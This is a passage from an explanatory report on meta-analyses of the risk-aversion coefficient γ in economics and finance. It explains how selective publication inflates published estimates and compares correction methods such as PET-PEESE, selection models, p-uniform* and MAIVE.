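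Haddaway, Collins and colleagues (2015), in *The Role of Google Scholar in Evidence Reviews*, tested Google Scholar on published reviews in environmental science. It showed only the first 1,000 results of any search, did not explain their order, and did not allow terms nested in brackets, which the risk aversion query contains. It also missed some important literature in five of six cases. They concluded that reviewers should not rely on Google Scholar alone. Elminejad and colleagues do not explain how they got past the first 1,000 results, though splitting the search by year would be one way.

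They chose Google Scholar because it covers almost everything online and searches the full text, which matters when an estimate may be in a table deep inside a paper about something else. Irsova and colleagues add that a single query in a single database is easier for others to repeat. They recommend reading the first 500 abstracts, checking the works that the chosen studies cite most often, and then searching separately for recent papers, which rarely appear near the top of the results because they have few citations. For the risk aversion study, the researchers read three times as many abstracts, but the paper describes neither follow-up search.

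The sample therefore probably leans towards older and better-known papers. That could raise the average, because some researchers argue that the most cited results tend to be the most exaggerated. The data cannot show how large the effect is because they include nothing from the other 2,330 studies.

### Many estimates from one paper

The 92 studies contain an average of 11 estimates each, because researchers usually report several results using different instruments, assets or periods. Irsova and colleagues include all of them in the meta-analysis because it is often hard to say which estimate represents a study, and picking one discards information about how the choice of method affects the result.

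A paper with 40 estimates has 40 times as much influence on the raw mean as a paper with one. Estimates from the same paper also share data and methods, so treating them as independent would make the average look more certain than it is. To address these problems, Elminejad and colleagues calculate standard errors that allow errors to be correlated within a study, and in one version of their analysis they give every study the same total weight.

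Counting each estimate equally can lead to substantially different conclusions from counting each study equally, as it did in research on whether smaller classes help pupils. For the calibrations, the choice makes little difference. Counting only the value that each paper stresses most gives a median of 5.9, compared with 6 for all the values.

### Sorting by journal

Elminejad and colleagues classified each published study as economics or finance using its journal's category in the Web of Science, a citation database. If the database listed a journal under both, they used the category of the most similar journal in another ranking. They classified unpublished papers by where the corresponding author usually publishes.

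They call this classification crude and concede that two studies with much the same method can fall into different groups. Ravi Bansal, for example, co-wrote work on long-run risk that appeared in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2007 and the *Review of Financial Studies* in 2013, so the journal rule puts the 2007 paper in economics and the 2013 paper in finance. The researchers defend the rule as clear and simple, since it places every study in exactly one group, while a rule based on data or methods would need more subjective judgements. They also argue that the sharp difference between the two sets of estimates suggests the split is informative.

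A journal's field predicts the size of an estimate, but the difference between fields doesn't explain why. The reason may be method. Finance papers mostly study asset markets alone, applying regressions or the generalized method of moments to share returns, while economics papers more often estimate a model of the whole economy. If so, the journal roughly indicates the method, and readers could use the average for the kind of evidence they trust more.

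The other possibility is that editors, referees and authors in the two fields expect different answers. A γ of 30 may look like a mistake to a macroeconomist but ordinary to someone who works on the equity premium. An author who gets 30 may then send the paper to a finance journal, or look harder for an error before sending it to an economics journal. Grouping the estimates by journal would then partly group them by size, and the gap between the medians of 1.3 and 17.8 would reflect the two professions' expectations more than how people treat risk.

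## How selective publication inflates the average

Nearly all economists expect γ to be positive, because a negative γ would mean that people would pay to make their standard of living riskier. An author who gets a negative estimate, or one so close to zero that it could be noise, has good reason to suspect the data or the method. An author who gets an estimate that is far too high has much less reason to do so, and this difference pushes up the published average.

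### Why low estimates disappear

Suppose the true γ is 1 and two researchers estimate it from small, noisy samples. By chance, one gets 9 and the other gets −7. The researcher with −7 can see that something is wrong and might try different instruments, drop an unusual decade or abandon the project. The researcher with 9 has made an equally large error but is less likely to notice, because γ has no upper limit and 9 is below the bound that Mehra and Prescott called reasonable. The two original estimates average 1, the true value. If only the 9 is published, the published average is 9. If the −7 becomes a 2 on re-estimation and both results are published, the average is 5.5.

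This distortion is publication bias. Some writers use the term only for results that go unpublished, and use "p-hacking" for trying out samples and methods until a result is statistically significant. Irsova and colleagues note that meta-analysts usually cannot tell the two apart because they see only the published results, so "publication bias" often covers both. Researchers contribute to the bias as well as journals. Stanley and Doucouliagos, in *Meta-Regression Approximations to Reduce Publication Selection Bias*, note that researchers know about the preference for significant results and tend to select them even for working papers and theses. The 15 unpublished papers in the sample for γ therefore offer little protection against the bias.

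Selective publication does not require dishonesty. Elminejad and colleagues argue that setting aside a negative estimate of γ usually improves the individual study, since such an estimate probably reflects a problem in the data or method. But this inflates the average across the literature, because researchers rarely examine very high estimates as critically. They quote the economist Harald Uhlig's story about a conference at which Ben Bernanke presented evidence on monetary policy that agreed with theory. When Christopher Sims asked whether he would have presented the results if they had not agreed, Bernanke half-joked that he presumably would not have been invited.

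This filter is probably stronger for γ than for many other quantities. Doucouliagos and Stanley (2008), in *Theory Competition and Selectivity*, found that selection is more likely and the bias more severe in areas where theory allows only one sign. Where rival theories predict different results, an author can defend a finding in either direction. The filter is incomplete, since some negative estimates of γ are published. Distrust of very high values may also partly offset it in economics journals.

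### Selection when the true value is one

The size of the bias depends on how noisy the estimates are. By convention, an estimate is significantly positive if it is more than 1.96 standard errors above zero. If researchers report only significantly positive estimates, and estimates follow a bell curve around the true γ, then

average reported estimate = γ + SE × λ(1.96 − γ/SE)

where SE is the standard error and λ(c) is the height of the standard bell curve at c divided by the area under the curve to the right of c. Stanley and Doucouliagos use this formula as the starting point for their corrections. The table applies it to a true γ of 1.

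| Standard error | Lowest estimate that counts as significant | Share of estimates that reach it | Average reported estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 99.9% | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 52% | 1.4 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 17% | 2.5 |
| 2 | 3.9 | 7% | 4.8 |
| 5 | 9.8 | 4% | 11.8 |

Suppose the true γ is 1 and only statistically significant positive estimates are reported. Selection has almost no effect on estimates with a standard error of 0.2, because nearly all of them are significant. With a standard error of 5, an estimate has to reach 9.8 to be reported, so every reported estimate is at least 9.8 times the true value. The average of equal numbers of reported estimates with standard errors of 0.2, 1 and 5 is 5.1, even if each estimate was calculated correctly.

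In practice, selection is only partial. If half of the reported estimates with a standard error of 5 were first attempts, published whatever the result, the average for that row would fall from 11.8 to 6.4. The bias would still be large and would still grow with the standard error. Elminejad and colleagues compare this pattern to people raising their voices in a noisy room, because researchers with noisier data have to search harder for an estimate large enough to be significant.

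### The funnel plot

If selection raises noisy estimates more than precise ones, a funnel plot should show it. This plot has the estimates on the horizontal axis and their precision on the vertical axis. Without selection, the most precise estimates should cluster near the true value at the top, and the less precise ones should spread out evenly on both sides lower down, like an upside-down funnel. If researchers drop low estimates, the lower left of the funnel will be thin or empty.

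The funnel plot for γ is lopsided. The most precise estimates cluster around 1, and there are fewer imprecise estimates on the low side than on the high side. The published plot covers only estimates between −10 and 10, which leaves out at least half of the finance estimates, whose median is 17.8. The full set of estimates is therefore more lopsided than the plot shows.

A funnel plot can be lopsided without selective publication. When researchers estimate γ by dividing by a small covariance, an error that inflates the estimate also inflates its standard error. Such errors would stretch the lower right of the funnel even if authors published every estimate.

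The cluster at the top could also be partly an artefact of the version of the Epstein-Zin equation that holds automatically when γ is 1. As the computer's search approaches that value, the equation's errors shrink towards zero, and the reported standard error tends to shrink with them. Some estimates near 1 may therefore look very precise but contain little information about how people treat risk.

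### Fitting a line through the funnel

In 1997 the medical researcher Matthias Egger and his colleagues proposed a simple test of whether a funnel is lopsided, which regresses the estimates on their standard errors:

estimate = intercept + slope × standard error + noise

The slope measures how much the estimates rise as their standard errors increase. Without selection, it should be zero, provided nothing else links estimates to their standard errors. The intercept is the estimate the line predicts for a study with a standard error of zero. Since selection hardly affects very precise studies, meta-analysts read the intercept as the corrected mean.

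Noisy estimates scatter more widely around the line, so each one is less informative. Meta-analysts therefore weight each estimate by its inverse variance, one divided by the square of its standard error. An estimate with a standard error of 0.2 counts 25 times as much as one with a standard error of 1, and 625 times as much as one with a standard error of 5.

These weights can let a few estimates dominate. An estimate of γ with a standard error of 0.01 gets as much weight as 10,000 estimates with a standard error of 1. Haghnejad and Farahati (2024) explain in *An Overview of Meta-Analytic Methods for Economic Research* that pure inverse-variance weights are based on a model in which every study estimates the same true value. If true values differ between studies, the usual alternative is a random-effects average, which adds the variance of the true values to each study's own variance. This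 makes the weights more equal, which gives more weight to the noisy estimates that selection distorts most. In Stanley and Doucouliagos' simulations, the random-effects average was at least as biased as the simpler weighted average whenever there was selection, and usually more biased.

A straight line can also underestimate γ. In the table for a true γ of 1, the average reported estimate hardly rises at first as the standard error grows, then climbs steeply, so a straight line through these averages meets the vertical axis too low. Fitting the weighted line to the rows for standard errors of 0.2, 1 and 5 gives an intercept of 0.58 instead of 1.

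Stanley and Doucouliagos recommend replacing the standard error with its square:

estimate = intercept + slope × (standard error)² + noise

This is the precision-effect estimate with standard error, or PEESE. Its fitted curve is flat at a standard error of zero and gets steeper as the standard error grows, as it should if there is a genuine effect. On the same three rows, its intercept is 1.02.

If the true value is zero, the average reported estimate is about 2.3 times the standard error at every level of noise, so the straight line is the correct shape and PEESE gives an intercept that is too high. Stanley and Doucouliagos simulated literatures of 80 estimates in which authors reported only significantly positive results. The ranges in the table reflect how much the true effects varied from study to study.

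| True effect | Average intercept, straight line | Average intercept, PEESE |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.07 to 0.37 | 0.46 to 0.86 |
| 1 | 0.68 to 0.80 | 0.94 to 1.21 |

They therefore proposed a two-step rule, PET-PEESE. The meta-analyst first fits the straight line and tests whether its intercept differs from zero. If it does, the corrected mean is the PEESE intercept. Otherwise, it is the straight-line intercept. Irsova and colleagues recommend this rule as the baseline among funnel-based methods.

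### Results for γ

Elminejad and colleagues fitted the straight line in four ways:

- The standard version pools all the estimates, weighting them by inverse variance.
- Study fixed effects compare estimates only with others from the same paper, which removes anything that is constant within a paper, such as a country or data set that all its estimates share.
- Between effects compare the averages of different papers.
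- The study-weighted version gives every paper the same total weight.

| | Economics, slope | Economics, corrected mean | Finance, slope | Finance, corrected mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.39 | 1.09 | 1.86 | 2.39 |
| Study fixed effects | 1.41 (not significant) | 1.08 | 3.48 | 1.11 |
| Between effects | 4.12 | 0.71 | 0.82 (not significant) | 3.22 |
| Study-weighted | 3.60 | 0.82 | 2.17 (not significant) | 2.89 |

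Correcting for selective publication lowers the mean from 7.5 to between 0.7 and 1.1 in economics, and from 45 to between 1.1 and 3.2 in finance. In the gamble between 50,000 and 100,000 dollars a year, a person with the raw economics mean would accept a certain income of about 55,500 dollars instead, and a person with the raw finance mean would accept about 50,800. A person with the corrected mean would accept 70,400 to 72,000 dollars using the economics estimates and 62,700 to 70,200 using the finance estimates.

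For all 1,021 estimates, the corrected mean is between 1.1 and 1.6, and the slope is significant in every version of the test except the between-effects one. All twelve slopes are positive, and eight are significant at the 5 percent level. The test often misses selection, so the four insignificant slopes are weak evidence against bias.

In finance, noisier estimates are clearly higher than more precise ones within the same paper, which fits authors searching harder when their results are noisy. In economics, the link between noise and estimate size is statistically significant only in the versions of the test that rely more on comparing different papers. Papers differ in their data and methods, so some of that link may reflect those differences rather than selection.

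Some of the slopes are also steeper than selection for significance can easily explain. If authors applied only the usual 1.96 threshold, the slope could not exceed about 2.3, its value when the true γ is zero. The steep economics slopes are imprecise enough to be compatible with 2.3, but the finance slope, with a standard error of 0.17, is too far above it at 3.48. Authors may be selecting for stronger results than the 5 percent level requires, or the noisy estimates may be high partly because both they and their standard errors come from dividing by a small number. In the second case, part of the slope would not reflect selection.

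Elminejad and colleagues also calculated 95 percent intervals for the corrected mean in the standard and study-weighted versions, using wild bootstrap, a resampling method that suits data with few independent studies. For economics, the intervals are 0.65 to 2.06 in the standard version and 0.35 to 1.46 in the study-weighted one. For finance, they are 0.81 to 4.01 and 1.06 to 4.89. All four are well below 10, the most common calibration, and the standard interval for finance includes 1. The intervals account for sampling noise but not for the possibility that the assumed straight line is wrong.

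All of the intercepts are significantly above zero, so under the PET-PEESE rule the regressions should use the squared standard error. Elminejad and colleagues report regressions that use the unsquared standard error, so their corrected means are probably somewhat low. If the shortfall were 20 to 32 percent, as in the simulations with complete selection, a corrected mean of 1.1 would imply a true mean of about 1.4 to 1.6, still far below 7.5.

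### How common such bias is in economics

Economists have found publication bias in most areas they have checked, but the correction for γ is unusually large. Ioannidis, Stanley and Doucouliagos (2017), in *The power of bias in economics research*, examined 64,076 estimates from more than 6,700 studies in 159 areas of economics. For each area, they averaged only the estimates precise enough to have at least an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect, and compared that average with the usual published result. Nearly 80 percent of the reported effects were exaggerated, typically by a factor of two, and a third by a factor of four or more.

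The cause is largely low statistical power, which is the chance that a study will get a significant result when there is a real effect. Ioannidis and colleagues explain that a study needs a standard error no larger than the true effect divided by 2.8 to have 80 percent power. If γ is 1, that means a standard error of 0.36 or less. They found a median power of at most 18 percent across economics. This is close to the 17 percent in the worked example for a standard error of 1, where complete selection raised the average to 2.5 times the true value. In *Selective and (mis)leading economics journals*, Askarov, Doucouliagos and colleagues (2024) found a median power of 7 percent among 22,281 estimates from 31 leading journals. They concluded that authors or journals had selected 26 percent of the reported results.

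Other surveys also find that published effects in economics are exaggerated about twofold. *Footprint of Publication Selection Bias on Meta-Analyses in Medicine, Environmental Sciences, Psychology* (Bartoš, Maier and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed more than 68,000 meta-analyses, including 327 in economics. It estimated that effects are overstated by a factor of 2.16 in economics, 1.78 in environmental sciences, 1.62 in medicine and 1.39 in psychology. In economics, 74 percent of the meta-analyses showed evidence of selection, compared with 48 percent in medicine, where researchers often have to register a trial before running it. *Conventional Wisdom, Meta-Analysis, and Research Revision in Economics* (Gechert, Mey and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 24 influential meta-analyses and found significant publication bias in 17. Correcting for the bias typically reduced the effects by 45 to 60 percent.

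Kantova, Havranek and colleagues (2026), in *The Elasticity of Substitution between Native and Immigrant Labor*, used methods similar to those for γ to study how far immigration lowers immigrants' wages relative to those of native workers. Correcting for selective publication reduced the estimated effect by about 40 percent, an ordinary size for such corrections.

Elminejad and colleagues estimate that selective publication exaggerates the mean γ about sevenfold in both economics and finance. The economics figure is the raw mean of 7.5 divided by a corrected mean near 1. The finance figure holds only if the corrected mean is near 7, the top of the 2 to 7 range they settled on after trying other methods. The straight-line corrections give finance means of 1.1 to 3.2, which imply an exaggeration of 14-fold or more.

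Publication bias explains only part of this gap. A few huge, very noisy estimates also raise the raw mean, and the regression gives them almost no weight. In the worked example, inverse-variance weighting without a fitted line cuts the average from 5.1 to 1.07. Extreme values barely affect the median, which in economics is 1.26. That is only slightly above the corrected mean, so the typical economics estimate needs little correction. In finance, the median is 17.8, still about 6 to 16 times the corrected mean.

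Corrections can exceed twofold for quantities that authors expect to have a particular sign. Economists estimate the value of a statistical life from the extra pay that workers demand for dangerous jobs, and few would publish a negative estimate. When Stanley and Doucouliagos applied PEESE to 39 such estimates, the average fell nearly sixfold, from $9.5 million to $1.67 million.

The best check on a corrected mean is a large replication that researchers registered in advance, because they would report the result whatever it was. Irsova and colleagues cite a comparison with such replications in which PET-PEESE did better than other corrections, but the gains may be small. *Forecasting Replication Study Results from Meta-Analyses* (2026) reports that three standard corrections, including PET-PEESE, did not bring meta-analyses meaningfully closer to replication results. Nobody has run a preregistered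 replication of an Euler equation study of γ. Preregistration suits experiments better, because economists can look at existing consumption and share price data before they register a plan.

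## Five further corrections and why they disagree

The straight-line regressions assume that publication bias grows in proportion to the standard error. Elminejad and colleagues also tried five methods that drop this assumption. In economics, all five give an average γ between 0.4 and 1.2, close to the straight-line results. In finance, the five averages range from 0.6 to 11.2, so the finance average depends heavily on the method.

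### How the methods work

All five methods start from the published estimates and their standard errors.

Ioannidis and colleagues proposed averaging only the estimates from adequately powered studies. The meta-analyst takes the inverse-variance average of all the estimates as a provisional true value and divides it by 2.8 to get the largest standard error that gives 80 percent power. The meta-analyst then drops every estimate with a larger standard error and averages the rest. In the earlier example, the true γ is 1, authors report only significant results, and estimates with standard errors of 0.2, 1 and 5 average 1.0, 2.5 and 11.8. The provisional average is 1.07, so the cut-off is 0.38. Only the estimates with a standard error of 0.2 remain, and they average 1.0, the true value.

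This method assumes that the most precise estimates are close to the truth. If bias has inflated the provisional average, the cut-off will be too lenient. Haghnejad and Farahati report that the method generally reduces bias compared with traditional averages and also performs well when there is no bias.

Andrews and Kasy (2017), in *Identification of and correction for publication bias*, try to estimate how many results are missing and correct for them. They assume that each study has its own true value, drawn from some distribution, and that its estimate equals that value plus noise. They also assume that the chance of publication depends only on the t-ratio, which is the estimate divided by its standard error. In the version usually applied, this chance is constant within ranges of the t-ratio, such as the range containing all significantly positive results.

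Suppose 1,000 studies estimate γ, whose true value is 1, with a standard error of 1. About 170 will get significantly positive estimates, averaging 2.5, and the other 830 will average 0.7. If journals publish all of the first group and a tenth of the second, the published average is 1.9. A meta-analyst who knows these rates can count each published result from the second group ten times, which brings the average back to 1.

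In practice the meta-analyst has to estimate the chance of publication. Without selection, the results of noisy studies should look like those of precise studies with more random error added. If the noisy studies contain fewer insignificant results than this predicts, the size of the shortfall indicates how strong the selection is. This method gives only relative probabilities, because halving the chance of publication for every result would leave the published averages unchanged. Andrews and Kasy estimated that significant results in experimental economics and psychology were over 30 times more likely to be published than insignificant ones. For studies finding that minimum wages reduce employment, the ratio was about 3.

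The economist Chishio Furukawa's stem method averages only the most precise estimates, which sit at the top of the funnel plot. Including less precise estimates makes the average less noisy, but it also brings in studies that selection has distorted more. The method estimates both effects and chooses the number of estimates that minimizes the expected squared error, which combines bias and noise. It makes no assumption about the exact form of selection, but the result may rest on a small number of studies.

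Pedro Bom and Heiko Rachinger's endogenous kink method fits a line with a bend. Below some standard error, nearly every estimate is significant, so selection removes almost none and the line is flat. Above that point, the line rises with the standard error. The meta-analyst uses a first estimate of the true mean to calculate where the bend should be, then fits the line. The height of the flat part is the corrected mean.

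Robbie van Aert and Marcel van Assen developed p-uniform* for psychology. For a trial value of γ, it calculates the probability of an estimate at least as large as each study's, given that the estimate was significant (or, for insignificant estimates, that it was not). For a significant estimate of 2.5 with a standard error of 1, this probability is 25 percent if γ is 0, 40 percent if γ is 1 and 60 percent if γ is 2. At the correct γ, the probabilities should be spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent across the studies. If most of them are low, the trial value is too low.

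### The results

| Method | All studies | Economics | Standard error, economics | Finance | Standard error, finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adequately powered average | 1.32 | 1.17 | 0.25 | 2.5 | 0.7 |
| Andrews-Kasy selection model | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.03 | 11.2 | 1.2 |
| Stem method | 1.47 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 6.1 | 0.9 |
| Endogenous kink | 1.20 | 1.09 | 0.05 | 2.4 | 0.1 |
| p-uniform* | 0.37 | 0.37 | not reported | 0.6 | not reported |

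The disagreement in economics has little practical importance. A person with the highest of the five values would accept a guaranteed 70,000 dollars a year instead of the gamble between 50,000 and 100,000, and a person with the lowest would accept about 73,400. In finance, the amounts range more widely, from 53,500 to 72,300 dollars.

However, the agreement in economics is weak evidence because the methods are not independent. The endogenous kink results match the straight-line results to three decimal places in economics, in finance and in the full sample. The calculation must have put the bend at a standard error of zero, which makes the method identical to the straight-line regression, so it adds no information about γ. Bom and Rachinger's formula does this when true values vary a lot relative to their average. The method's standard error of 0.05 in economics is also misleading, since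 the straight-line regression gives the same estimate a standard error of 0.26 after allowing for the correlation between estimates from the same paper.

The adequately powered average relies on much the same precise estimates as the straight line, and many of those are close to 1. The stem result for economics is too noisy to add much, because its two-standard-error interval runs from −0.3 to 1.3.

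The selection model's estimates of the mean are inconsistent: 0.91 in economics, 11.2 in finance and 0.96 for all studies. Finance supplies 42 percent of the estimates, so the first two figures imply an overall mean of around 5. For all three to be right, finance would have to make up only about half a percent of all research, published and unpublished. The model is probably estimating the centre of the largest cluster of true values, which is near 1 in the full sample, rather than their average. Its standard error of 0.03 in economics does not reflect this problem.

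The five corrections give values of γ in finance that differ by a factor of 18, a much wider spread than in a similar meta-analysis of board diversity. Hozova, Havranek and Irsova (2026), in *Do Female Directors Raise ESG Ratings?*, used the same corrections, along with linear regressions, to study whether companies with more women on their boards get better environmental, social and governance ratings. The average reported effect was about 0.28 rating points for each extra percentage point of women, and the corrected effects ranged from about 0.08 to 0.17, a factor of two.

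The finance results probably differ mainly because the methods weight the estimates differently. The adequately powered average and the kink method use inverse-variance weights, so a few very precise estimates dominate. The selection model and the stem method allow true values to differ between studies, which makes the weights more equal and gives the many large, noisy finance estimates more influence. The weighting matters less in economics because the typical estimate is close to the most precise ones.

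Elminejad and colleagues conclude from these results that γ averages around 1 in economics and 2 to 6 in finance. (The upper limit of 7 in their abstract comes from a later regression on study characteristics.) The finance range leaves out the highest result, 11.2, and the lowest, 0.6. Their reasons for treating the two methods behind these results differently from the rest both depend on an assumption about standard errors.

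### The uncorrelatedness assumption

The uncorrelatedness assumption is that, without publication bias, estimates would be unrelated to their standard errors. Under this assumption, a meta-analyst can treat any link between the two as a sign of publication bias. The assumption comes from medical research, where a trial's standard error depends mostly on how many patients it enrolled, and that number has no obvious connection with how well the drug works.

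Some of the choices economists make when they analyse data affect both the estimate and the standard error. Elminejad and colleagues give the example of instrumental variables, which can remove a bias from an estimate but also make it less precise. If the bias was downwards, the studies that remove it will have higher estimates and larger standard errors, and a meta-analyst will mistake the difference for selection.

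Simple arithmetic can produce the same pattern in estimates of γ. For simplicity, suppose the equity premium is known to be 6 percentage points, and an economist estimates γ by dividing it by the covariance between share returns and consumption growth. The covariance is 0.006 in one sample and 0.003 in another, with a standard error of 0.001 in both.

- In the first sample, γ is 0.06 / 0.006 = 10. The covariance has a standard error of a sixth of its value, so the estimate of γ has one of about 1.7.
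- In the second sample, γ is 0.06 / 0.003 = 20. The covariance has a standard error of a third of its value, so the estimate of γ has one of about 6.7.

Halving the covariance doubles the estimate and quadruples its standard error. If many published estimates of γ come from ratios like this, high estimates will be noisy even if authors publish everything. Low estimates could also be noisy, because household surveys include few shareholders, and estimates for shareholders are often lower than estimates for the whole population.

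A small example shows how much this can matter. Suppose three studies of different groups estimate γ at 2, 10 and 30, with standard errors of 0.2, 1 and 3. Each estimate is ten standard errors above zero, so no author had any reason to hide or change a result, and we can assume no studies went unpublished.

| Method | Average γ |
|---|---|
| Plain mean | 14 |
| Random-effects average | about 13 |
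| Inverse-variance mean | 2.4 |
| Adequately powered average | 2.0 |
| PEESE, using the squared standard error | 2.0 |
| Straight line through the funnel | 0 |

The inverse-variance mean is 2.4 because the first estimate gets 25 times the weight of the second and 225 times the weight of the third. The straight line does worse because each estimate is exactly ten times its standard error, so the line passes through all three points and through zero. A meta-analyst using it would conclude that γ is zero and that the published figures were entirely the result of selection, although nobody suppressed any results.

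The best average depends on why the estimates differ. If the three groups have different attitudes to risk, their average γ is 14. If everybody has a γ of 2 and the two noisier studies used poor methods, the precise estimate is right and the weighting helped. The estimates and standard errors are the same in both cases, so the meta-analyst needs other information to choose between the two explanations. The finance literature has a similar problem, since its median estimate is 17.8 but inverse-variance corrections give about 2.4.

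Elminejad and colleagues consider p-uniform* conceptually better than the other methods for γ because it works with p-values and so, they argue, does not need the uncorrelatedness assumption. This is doubtful, because p-uniform* must also use the standard errors. The three estimates in the example have the same t-ratio and therefore the same p-value, so a method that used only p-values would give the same result for a γ of 2 as for a γ of 30. If the standard errors are related to the true values, p-uniform* can be wrong too. The 0.4 in economics and 0.6 in finance are therefore not a safe lower bound on what a better method would find.

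### Testing the assumption

Elminejad and colleagues ran three sets of checks. The first uses Sebastian Kranz and Peter Pütz's test of the selection model. The test reweights the published estimates by their estimated chance of publication, to reconstruct the literature as it would look without selection. It then calculates the correlation between the log of the estimates' absolute values and the log of their standard errors. Elminejad and colleagues say this correlation should be zero if the model's assumptions hold. They find 0.61 in the full sample, 0.52 in economics and 0.53 in finance, and conclude that the model probably does not work well for γ.

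That is why they set aside the finance result of 11.2. But the test rejects the model about equally in economics, so it is as good a reason to drop the economics result of 0.91, which they still count as support for a mean near 1.

The test as they describe it also has a problem, because noisy estimates tend to be larger in absolute size. Suppose the true γ is always 1, half of the studies have a standard error of 0.1, the other half have a standard error of 10, and journals publish everything. All the assumptions of the selection model hold. Yet the estimates in the first half are all close to 1, while those in the second half are typically around 7 in absolute size, and the correlation is about 0.7. A correlation of 0.61 therefore does not show that the assumptions fail.

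For the second check, Elminejad and colleagues used only the 479 estimates with a p-value below 0.005. Researchers would probably have published such strong results anyway, so any link between these estimates and their standard errors should come from something other than selection. The regression slope was 3.65, with a 95 percent interval of 3.3 to 4.1. They took this as evidence against the uncorrelatedness assumption.

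Most of this slope comes from including only estimates with p-values below 0.005. These estimates are more than 2.81 standard errors from zero, so one with a standard error of 1 has to be at least 2.81, and one with a standard error of 5 at least 14. If the true γ is 0, the formula for the average reported estimate, with 2.81 in place of 1.96, gives an average of 3.1 standard errors for the estimates that pass. If the true γ is 1, estimates that pass with standard errors of 0.2, 1 and 5 will average 1.0, 3.2 and 15.6, and a weighted line through these averages has a slope of 2.9. So a slope of about 3 would appear even if estimates and standard errors were unrelated before this filter.

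The remaining 0.6 or so is also weak evidence. The calculation assumes one true γ, but the true value may differ between studies and be very high in a few. If the share of true values above any level falls with the cube of that level, then, ignoring noise, the values that pass the filter average 1.5 times the minimum, which gives a slope of 4.2. Elminejad and colleagues also ran the regression on eleven subsets of the data, including economics papers, developing countries, experiments and annual data, and found slopes between 2.9 and 4.3. Such similar slopes from such different data suggest that the filter is responsible for them.

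Neither check shows that the uncorrelatedness assumption fails for γ. The arithmetic of ratios and the variety of methods economists use are better reasons to doubt the assumption.

In the second check, 47 percent of the estimates have a p-value below 0.005. A filter that removed only insignificant results would rarely have affected estimates this significant. Either authors were selecting for something more than significance, or much of the gap between high and low estimates has another cause.

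Graham Elliott, Nikolay Kudrin and Kaspar Wüthrich developed the third set of checks, which test for p-hacking without the uncorrelatedness assumption. Without p-hacking, the number of results should fall steadily as the p-value rises, whatever the true effects are. A hump just below 0.05 suggests that authors reworked their analyses until the results were significant at the 5% level. One test looks for any range of p-values over which the number of results rises. The other also checks whether the p-value curve is higher or steeper than it could be without p-hacking.

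| | All studies | Economics | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results with a p-value of 0.15 or less | 755 | 409 | 346 |
| Test that the curve never rises | 0.004 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Test with limits on the curve's shape | 0.001 | 0.14 | 0.58 |

The last two rows are the p-values of the tests themselves, so the full sample shows clear signs of p-hacking and the separate fields do not. Combining the fields cannot create a false hump, because the sum of two falling curves also falls. The separate samples may be too small for the tests, which need a lot of data. However, rounding can also produce a hump. For example, a reported estimate of 0.2 with a standard error of 0.1 gives a t-ratio of exactly 2 and a p-value of 0.046. The tests do not measure how much p-hacking has changed the average, so they cannot help to choose between the estimates of 2 and 11 in finance.

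### Falsely precise estimates

The corrections also assume that the reported standard errors are right. In *Spurious precision in meta-analysis of observational research* (2025), Irsova, Bom and colleagues argued that this is often untrue outside experiments. Zuzana Irsova and Tomas Havranek worked on both that paper and the γ study.

A researcher with data on pupils over several years, for instance, has to decide whether to treat the observations as related within classes, within schools or within years. Each choice gives a different standard error. A researcher who wants a significant result can therefore get one by finding either a larger estimate or a smaller standard error. Irsova, Bom and colleagues point to a study of economics journals that began to require authors to share their data. Reported t-ratios fell afterwards, which suggests that some authors had been adjusting their data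 or results.

The two routes affect a meta-analysis differently. If researchers inflate their estimates, the plain mean is too high, and giving more weight to precise studies helps. If they shrink their standard errors, the plain mean is still correct, but weighting by precision introduces a bias because estimates with falsely small standard errors get too much weight.

*Spurious precision in meta-analysis of observational research* reports simulations of a mixture of the two. Each simulated literature contained 80 studies with a true effect of 1. If their first result was not positive and significant, half of the researchers replaced a control variable with a less suitable one, up to 50 times, until it was. This raised the estimate and lowered the standard error. With enough of this behaviour, the standard corrections were further from the true effect than the plain mean of the published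 estimates. The corrections tested included all of those used for γ except the stem method. In some cases they did worse than the plain mean when selection on standard errors was only about a third as strong as selection on estimates.

The researchers' solution is the meta-analysis instrumental variable estimator, or MAIVE. It uses sample size as an instrument, because it is usually harder to collect more data than to change how one calculates a standard error. MAIVE has two steps:

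1. Regress the squared standard errors on one divided by the sample size, and keep the fitted values. These are the variances one would expect from the amount of data alone.
2. Run the PET-PEESE correction with the fitted values in place of the reported variances, and without inverse-variance weights.

MAIVE assumes that sample size predicts the standard errors well and that researchers did not choose their sample sizes according to the effect they expected. Its estimates are less precise than those from ordinary corrections, so it suits large meta-analyses. In the simulations, it removed most of the bias, and it did about as well as the standard methods when the reported standard errors were sound.

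MAIVE usually gives a corrected mean closer to zero than PET-PEESE does. When Irsova, Bom and colleagues applied it to 310 meta-analyses, mostly in economics, this happened in 64 percent of them, and in 71 percent of the 239 where sample size was a very strong predictor. These comparisons do not show which estimate was closer to the truth.

For γ, the effect could be the opposite. The version of the Epstein-Zin equation that holds automatically when γ is 1 may have produced falsely precise estimates near 1. Inverse-variance methods would then give those estimates too much weight, and a method that ignored reported precision might put the mean above 1.

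### Combining corrections

Robust Bayesian meta-analysis averages over several corrections instead of choosing one. The analyst fits many models and weights each by how well it predicted the data. *Efficient Bayes Factor Sensitivity Analysis via Posterior Density Ratios* (2026) describes a version with 36 models, which differ in whether there is an effect, whether the true effect varies between studies, and which of nine descriptions of publication bias applies. The nine are no bias, six selection models, the straight line through the funnel, and PEESE. The paper applies the method to experiments that claimed to show people can sense the future. The evidence for this ability was overwhelming without a correction for publication bias and largely disappeared with one.

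Averaging protects an analyst against picking the wrong form of selection, but not against false precision, because all of the models use the reported standard errors. In the example with estimates of 2, 10 and 30, the models' results would still range from about 0 to 13, and the average would depend on which models best fitted three points.

Other researchers try to model the two kinds of bias separately. *Publication bias and p-hacking in the effect of COVID-19 on learning* (2026) combines MAIVE with a method by the statistician Maya Mathur. Her method allows significant results in the expected direction to differ from other results both in their chance of publication and in how biased the underlying studies are. This seems to describe research on γ well, since an unexpected estimate may go unpublished or lead its author to try different instruments.

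### Corrections compared with replications

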